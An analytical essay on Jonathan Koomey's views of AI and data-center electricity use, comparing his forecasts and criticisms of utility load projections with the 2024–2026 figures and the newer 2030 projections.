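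Kann objected that the move to hyperscale data centers can't happen twice. AI companies already build at that scale, so they start with the efficient cooling and well-used servers that ordinary computing took years to acquire. The overhead ratio can't fall below 1, where all the electricity reaches the computing equipment. Ordinary servers could still be used more fully, since Mytton says they reach about 50% utilization in the best cloud facilities. But full utilization would only double their output, which isn't enough to repeat the fivefold reduction in servers per workload. Koomey essentially replied with the list of other improvements, so AI would have to repeat the result of the 2010s by different means.

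The industry's turn to efficiency also may not have caused the plateau. If efficiency had improved by 25% a year throughout, demand growth of 45% a year from 2000 to 2005 and 26% a year after 2010 would have produced the observed electricity figures without any change in the industry's priorities. Koomey correctly says that computing kept growing, but he gives no growth rate for the earlier period that would rule this explanation out. Sharing servers and renting space in the cloud also saved companies money on hardware, so they had reasons to do both that had little to do with electricity. There has been only one such cycle, so even a correct account of it would be weak evidence for a general rule.

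For AI, growth in demand matters at least as much as gains in efficiency. If demand doubled every year while efficiency improved by 25% a year, electricity use would rise 60% a year. In their 2020 article, Masanet, Koomey and their colleagues, who had documented the plateau, estimated that known improvements could hold electricity use roughly constant through one more doubling of demand, which would take only three years at the earlier growth rate. A month later, Masanet and Lei warned that demand for AI in particular might grow faster than efficiency during the 2020s.

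The plateau ended. Koomey and Masanet cite estimates that data centers' share of world electricity use rose from about 1% in 2020 to 1.5% in 2024. Servers with AI chips accounted for about 15% of data centers' electricity use in 2024, or a little over 0.2% of the world total. That is less than half of the roughly 0.5-point increase, so if these estimates are right, efficiency gains had also stopped offsetting growth in non-AI computing.

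Yet by at least one measure, efficiency in AI has recently improved much faster than it did in the 2010s. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, 33 times less than a year earlier. At the pace of the 2010s, a gain that large would have taken about 15 years. It came during a building boom, which is some evidence against the idea that companies neglect efficiency until a boom runs into limits, although power and chips were already scarce by then. The median is also a poor guide to total electricity use, because a few long reasoning tasks can use far more than many short requests. Koomey and Masanet wrote in 2026 that it was "not yet clear" how far efficiency would offset the growth in demand for AI.

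## Load forecasts: what Koomey said and what the figures show since

Uncertainty about AI's efficiency is expensive for utilities. A data center that draws as much power as a small city can be built in about a year, according to Canary Media's *Utilities are flying blind on data center demand*, but utilities plan 20 or 30 years ahead and recover the cost of a power plant from customers over decades. A better algorithm can spread to existing chips within months. If it halves the electricity used for each answer and people don't ask for twice as many answers, a utility may own a plant it doesn't need, and its other customers will pay for it. Forecasting too little demand raises the risk of blackouts, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026).

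DeepSeek's release was an example of an efficiency shock, a sudden improvement that upsets existing forecasts. Even without shocks, small differences in the assumed rate of improvement compound. If service demand grows by a fraction *d* each year and computing efficiency by a fraction *e*, then

$$\frac{\text{electricity use after } n \text{ years}}{\text{electricity use today}} = \left(\frac{1+d}{1+e}\right)^n$$

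The table shows this ratio for an invented case in which demand grows 50% a year.

| Annual gain in efficiency | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.4 | 2.5 | 6.2 |
| 40% | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 60% | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The highest result is less than twice the lowest after two years but almost twelve times as high after ten, even with no uncertainty about demand.

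### Why Koomey calls long forecasts guesswork

Koomey told Latitude Media he had learned from 30 years of energy forecasting that nobody can predict computing's electricity use more than a few years ahead. Companies' building plans give some idea of the next two or three years, though some projects will fall through. He said anyone who claims to know the figure for 2035 "is just making it up". The February 2025 report calls such projections "no better than guesswork".

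Utilities' past forecasts support Koomey. He and his colleagues collected forecasts from 14 utilities and grid operators that supply about three-quarters of US electricity, and found that the projections were usually too high from 2009 to 2023. ARI, an AI policy group, describes an earlier case in which utilities in the 1970s kept building for a growth trend that had already started to weaken.

Koomey gave several reasons for distrusting the new forecasts. Every forecast of data centers' electricity use depends on assumptions about demand and efficiency, but many forecasters don't publish theirs. Others take their assumptions from Nvidia's sales plans. Koomey said that even the International Energy Agency (IEA) had not released enough detail for him to reproduce its projections.

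Analysts aren't even sure how much electricity data centers used in the past. In October 2024, the IEA estimated that the world's data centers had used between 240 and 340 terawatt-hours in 2022. Its January 2024 estimate had been at the top of that range. Koomey explained that companies keep much of the data secret, and that the market-research firms that collect some of it release it late. By the time analysts have good figures for a fast-growing technology, those figures are two or three years out of date.

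Forecasters can also count the same project more than once. If a developer asks four utilities about a single 500-megawatt data center and each adds it to its forecast, the national total includes 2,000 megawatts for a project that will use 500. A single utility cannot easily detect this, and Koomey and colleagues found no public system for tracking projects nationwide. London Economics International (2025), a consultancy, also concluded that developers' business practices make forecasts too high. In an August 2026 talk in Ohio, Koomey quoted James Burke, chief executive of the power company Vistra, who thought the queues of projects waiting to connect to the grid might be three to five times too long.

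In his slides for that talk, Koomey adds that utilities earn money from new investment and that technology companies want power to be available in case they decide to build. But he also gives a legitimate reason for planning high, which is that an outage does more harm than an idle plant. So even a utility with an unbiased forecast might want to build more than it expects to need.

### Scenarios and contracts

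Koomey recommends that utilities plan for a wide range of scenarios instead of a single forecast. In the Ohio talk, he said the range should include a fall in AI's electricity use in the medium to long term. Koomey and colleagues also welcomed utilities' efforts to set stricter rules for which projects they count and to assign each project a probability of completion.

Koomey told Latitude Media that utilities can also reduce the damage from a bad forecast by making data centers pay upfront and sign take-or-pay contracts. These contracts charge the customer for an agreed amount of power even if it uses less. Suppose a data center reserves 100 megawatts and agrees to pay for at least 80. If better software cuts its use to 50, it still pays for 80, and other customers bear less of the cost of the unused capacity. Koomey expects these terms to discourage speculators too, since people are more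 selective when an inquiry costs them real money. He said Dominion, which serves the large data-center cluster in northern Virginia, already does this well.

These contracts are a good answer to efficiency shocks. They place the risk on AI companies, which know more than any utility about what their software will soon be able to do, and a regulator can require them without first settling how large the rebound will be. But they protect other customers only while they last, so a ten-year contract leaves those customers with part of the risk of a 30-year plant.

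Regulators have begun to adopt similar measures. According to RMI's *Planners have tools to manage large load forecast uncertainty*, the national association of state utility regulators recommends stricter terms for large customers, forecasts based on those terms, and comparisons of past forecasts with actual load.

The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, which hosted Koomey's Ohio talk, wanted to go further. In *OMA Says 'Enough' on Data Center Forecasts Nobody Can Prove* (2026), the association's president, Ryan Augsburger, told utilities to "prove the demand first". Its members buy a lot of electricity and would help pay for any overbuilding. But if Koomey is right, nobody can prove what demand will be in five years, and a utility that waited for proof would build too late to meet any demand that did arrive.

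### What Koomey expected in March 2025

Koomey dislikes giving numbers for the distant future, but he gave one when Kann described his bet that US data center capacity would more than double by 2030. Koomey took this to mean that data centers' share of national electricity use would rise from about 5% to 10% in five years. That would add about 1% a year to national demand, which he called manageable. Electric vehicles, heating and industry might add another 1 or 2%, for total growth of up to 3% a year, compared with about 0.5% over the previous two decades.

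Koomey came closest to a testable forecast when he said that another doubling would not surprise him, but that "probably that's about it". He expected use to level out after that as companies became more efficient.

He also doubted that demand would be as strong as the industry assumed. He said that AI models make mistakes and that companies are liable for what their AI agents tell people, just as they are for what their employees say. He thought it was an open question whether larger models would solve this. Past accuracy gains of 10 to 30% had taken about ten times as much computing, and each further tenfold increase would be harder to build. He also said OpenAI was "hemorrhaging cash" and had no obvious way to make a profit without far more demand and higher prices.

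The report published a month earlier had compared data centers with other sources of growth. Koomey and colleagues took the highest projection from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the power industry's research body, and added it to a scenario in which the rest of the economy electrifies quickly. Data centers then accounted for 25% of the growth in US electricity use from 2020 to 2030. They presented this as an upper bound. (Koomey's blog post announcing the report wrongly gives the 25% as a share of total electricity demand.)

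### What has happened to electricity use

US electricity use did not grow between 2018 and 2023, according to Koomey's Ohio slides. It then rose 2.1% in 2024 and 2.4% in 2025. Both figures are within the range he had called reasonable, and neither is the "explosive" national growth he was arguing against. They are also close to the utilities' 2023 forecasts, which implied growth of about 2.4% a year until 2033. Koomey and his colleagues had treated those forecasts with suspicion because they were so much higher than earlier ones.

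The growth is concentrated in a few states. Koomey (2026), in *My keynote address for the Ohio Manufacturers' Association*, lists Virginia, Texas, Georgia, California and Ohio, and notes that many states have had no growth. Of the four Ohio utility areas he examined, only AEP Ohio's had significant growth.

National electricity totals come from utilities' records, but data centers don't have to report their use in any standard way, so even past figures for them are estimates. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, updated the Lawrence Berkeley study that Koomey had worked on. They estimate that data centers used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 4.7% of US electricity. That was about 24 terawatt-hours, or 14%, more than in 2023. National use grew by about 84 terawatt-hours over the same period, so data centers accounted for a little over a quarter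 of the growth.

Data centers accounted for a larger share of the growth in US electricity use in 2025, at 43%. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers' use rose 22% that year, or about 42 terawatt-hours, although this is partly a projection because their equipment data stop in the autumn. National use grew by about 98 terawatt-hours. Data centers are already the largest single driver of growth in US electricity demand, according to Development Docket (2026), a news digest about data-center projects that cites IEA data. Worldwide, their electricity use rose 17% in 2025 while total electricity demand rose 3%, according to the IEA figures in Development Docket's *IEA* (2026).

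An increase of 42 terawatt-hours is about 1% of US electricity use, which matches the annual contribution Koomey had described. The 25% bound has been less accurate so far. It covers the whole decade, so later years could still bring the share down, but it relied on rapid growth in the rest of the economy that had not yet appeared. By the estimates that Smith and colleagues cite, data centers used 60 to 80 terawatt-hours around 2017. If they used about 234 in 2025, they added at least 150, while national use grew by only about 180 between 2018 and 2025, so all other uses combined hardly grew.

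In 2025, Koomey pointed out that bottom-up estimates showed data centers' share doubling in a few years, yet total US generation had not risen. Either other customers were using less or the estimates were too high. Smith and colleagues have since revised their figures for earlier years down slightly, mainly because fewer AI chips had shipped than they had thought. The growth is now easier to see in national data. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The effects of load growth on electricity prices in the United States* reports that electricity demand rose 3% in the commercial sector in 2024, compared with 2.5% in industry and 2% in homes, and attributes part of the commercial increase to data centers.

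### Projections for 2030

New projections are well above what Koomey expected.

| Source | Data centers' share of US electricity in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Koomey and colleagues' upper bound, February 2025 | about 8% |
| Koomey's remark to Latitude Media, March 2025 | about 10% |
| EPRI, February 2026 | 9 to 17% |
| Smith and colleagues, June 2026 | 11.8% (range 9.5 to 15.3%) |

The table understates the gap between Koomey and Berkeley Lab. For his 10% figure, Koomey assumed that all other electricity use stayed the same, but Smith and colleagues' 11.8% is based on an official forecast in which other use grows 24% between 2024 and 2030. If other use stayed at its 2024 level, their central projection of 649 terawatt-hours would be about 14% of the total. In that projection, data center electricity use doubles from its 2025 level by about 2028 and then keeps growing instead of leveling out. Even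 their lowest projection, 521 terawatt-hours, is more than double the 2025 figure.

Their method can't be used to predict the effect of an efficiency shock, because they deliberately leave out technological breakthroughs, market shifts and shortages of grid power. They start from forecasts of chip shipments, which is close to the practice Koomey criticized. Those forecasts are unstable. Between editions, the research firm IDC cut its forecast of AI chip shipments in 2030 by as much as half but raised its revenue forecast, because each chip was becoming more powerful and more expensive. Chip orders are a reliable guide for only six months to two years ahead, which is about as far as Koomey thinks anyone can forecast.

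How customers use the chips matters almost as much as how many they buy. Smith and colleagues calculate a server's average power as

$$P_{\text{average}} = u\,P_{\text{working}} + (1-u)\,P_{\text{idle}}$$

where *u* is utilization, the share of the server's computing capacity in use over the year. Take an invented server that draws 8 kilowatts when working and 2 when idle. At 20% utilization it averages 3.2 kilowatts. If utilization is 30% and idle power is 3 kilowatts, the average is 4.5, or 41% more from the same machine. When Smith and colleagues made similar changes for the servers that answer users' requests, their total for 2030 rose from 649 to 782 terawatt-hours. They had little measured data with which to choose between the two.

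EPRI's projections start from construction projects instead. In *Powering Intelligence 2026*, Wilson, Blanford and colleagues (2026) raised EPRI's range for data centers' electricity use in 2030 by 60%. EPRI's new low scenario, 9% of US electricity, is about as high as the projection that Koomey and colleagues had used as an extreme case. The low scenario assumes that most data centers under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning will be running by 2030, according to E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*. Thomas Wilson of EPRI told E&E News that a much more efficient server would have to spread very quickly to make much difference by 2028. That is a good argument about hardware, which companies replace over several years, but it is weaker for an advance like DeepSeek's, which ran on existing chips.

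Utilities' forecasts are higher still. In 2022, utilities expected peak demand to grow by 24 gigawatts over five years, according to *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the consultancy Grid Strategies. By 2025 they expected five-year growth of 166 gigawatts, about 90 of it from data centers. Market analysts thought data centers were unlikely to add much more than 65 gigawatts, so Grid Strategies concluded that utilities had probably overstated the growth by about 25 gigawatts.

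This supports Koomey's complaint about utilities, but it only compares forecasts with other forecasts. One of the benchmarks, from the investment bank TD Cowen, is based on expected chip shipments and dates from mid-2024. Even 65 gigawatts of new demand would use about 455 terawatt-hours a year if data centers run at 80% of their peak on average, as Duke Energy assumes in its planning. Added to data centers' use in 2025, that would slightly exceed Smith and colleagues' central projection for 2030. The full 90 gigawatts would take the total above the top of their range. So even after correcting for the exaggeration Koomey describes, projected growth is much faster than he expected.

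### Koomey's answer in 2026

Koomey and the energy consultancy GridLab published a guide for regulators in March 2026, a month after EPRI raised its scenarios. According to Koomey's summary, it advises regulators to examine the assumptions behind forecasts of explosive growth, to watch for duplicate connection requests and to remember that people have overestimated computing's energy use for decades.

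In the Ohio talk that August, he showed Berkeley Lab's new projection and said that conventional forecasts were probably at the high end of the possible range. They are based on the assumption that ever larger models will keep bringing benefits, which he doubts. He expected developers to run short of good training data, communities to resist new data centers, and smaller models, such as those of DeepSeek and its Chinese rival Z.ai, to be used for more tasks. Computing might also move to users' own devices, he said. He acknowledged that AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, were increasing demand.

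Koomey no longer offered a figure. He wrote on his summary slide that nobody has any idea what AI's electricity use will be "even a few years hence", though on another slide he predicted impressive growth in the near term. This is consistent with his view of forecasting, but it makes his claims harder to test. Almost any outcome would fit a wide range that includes declines, and "the high end" means little without numbers for the rest of the range.

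His doubts about revenue are easier to check. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's November article *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports 1.2 billion weekly users. The massive increase in demand that Koomey thought AI companies needed has arrived, despite any mistakes the models still make.

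Profit is less certain. Koomey says in his Ohio slides that AI services sell for far less than they cost to deliver. Anthropic's operating loss that quarter was $567 million, about 3% of its revenue, so at least one large company was close to covering its costs. But five big technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the IEA figures in Development Docket show that rising another 75% in 2026, to about $700 billion. Anthropic's revenue, at its third-quarter rate, would be about a tenth of that. The comparison is rough, since other companies sell AI too and the equipment lasts for years, but investment on this scale depends on much more revenue growth. Without it, companies could cut back on building well before 2030, and electricity use could fall short of the projections even if efficiency doesn't improve.
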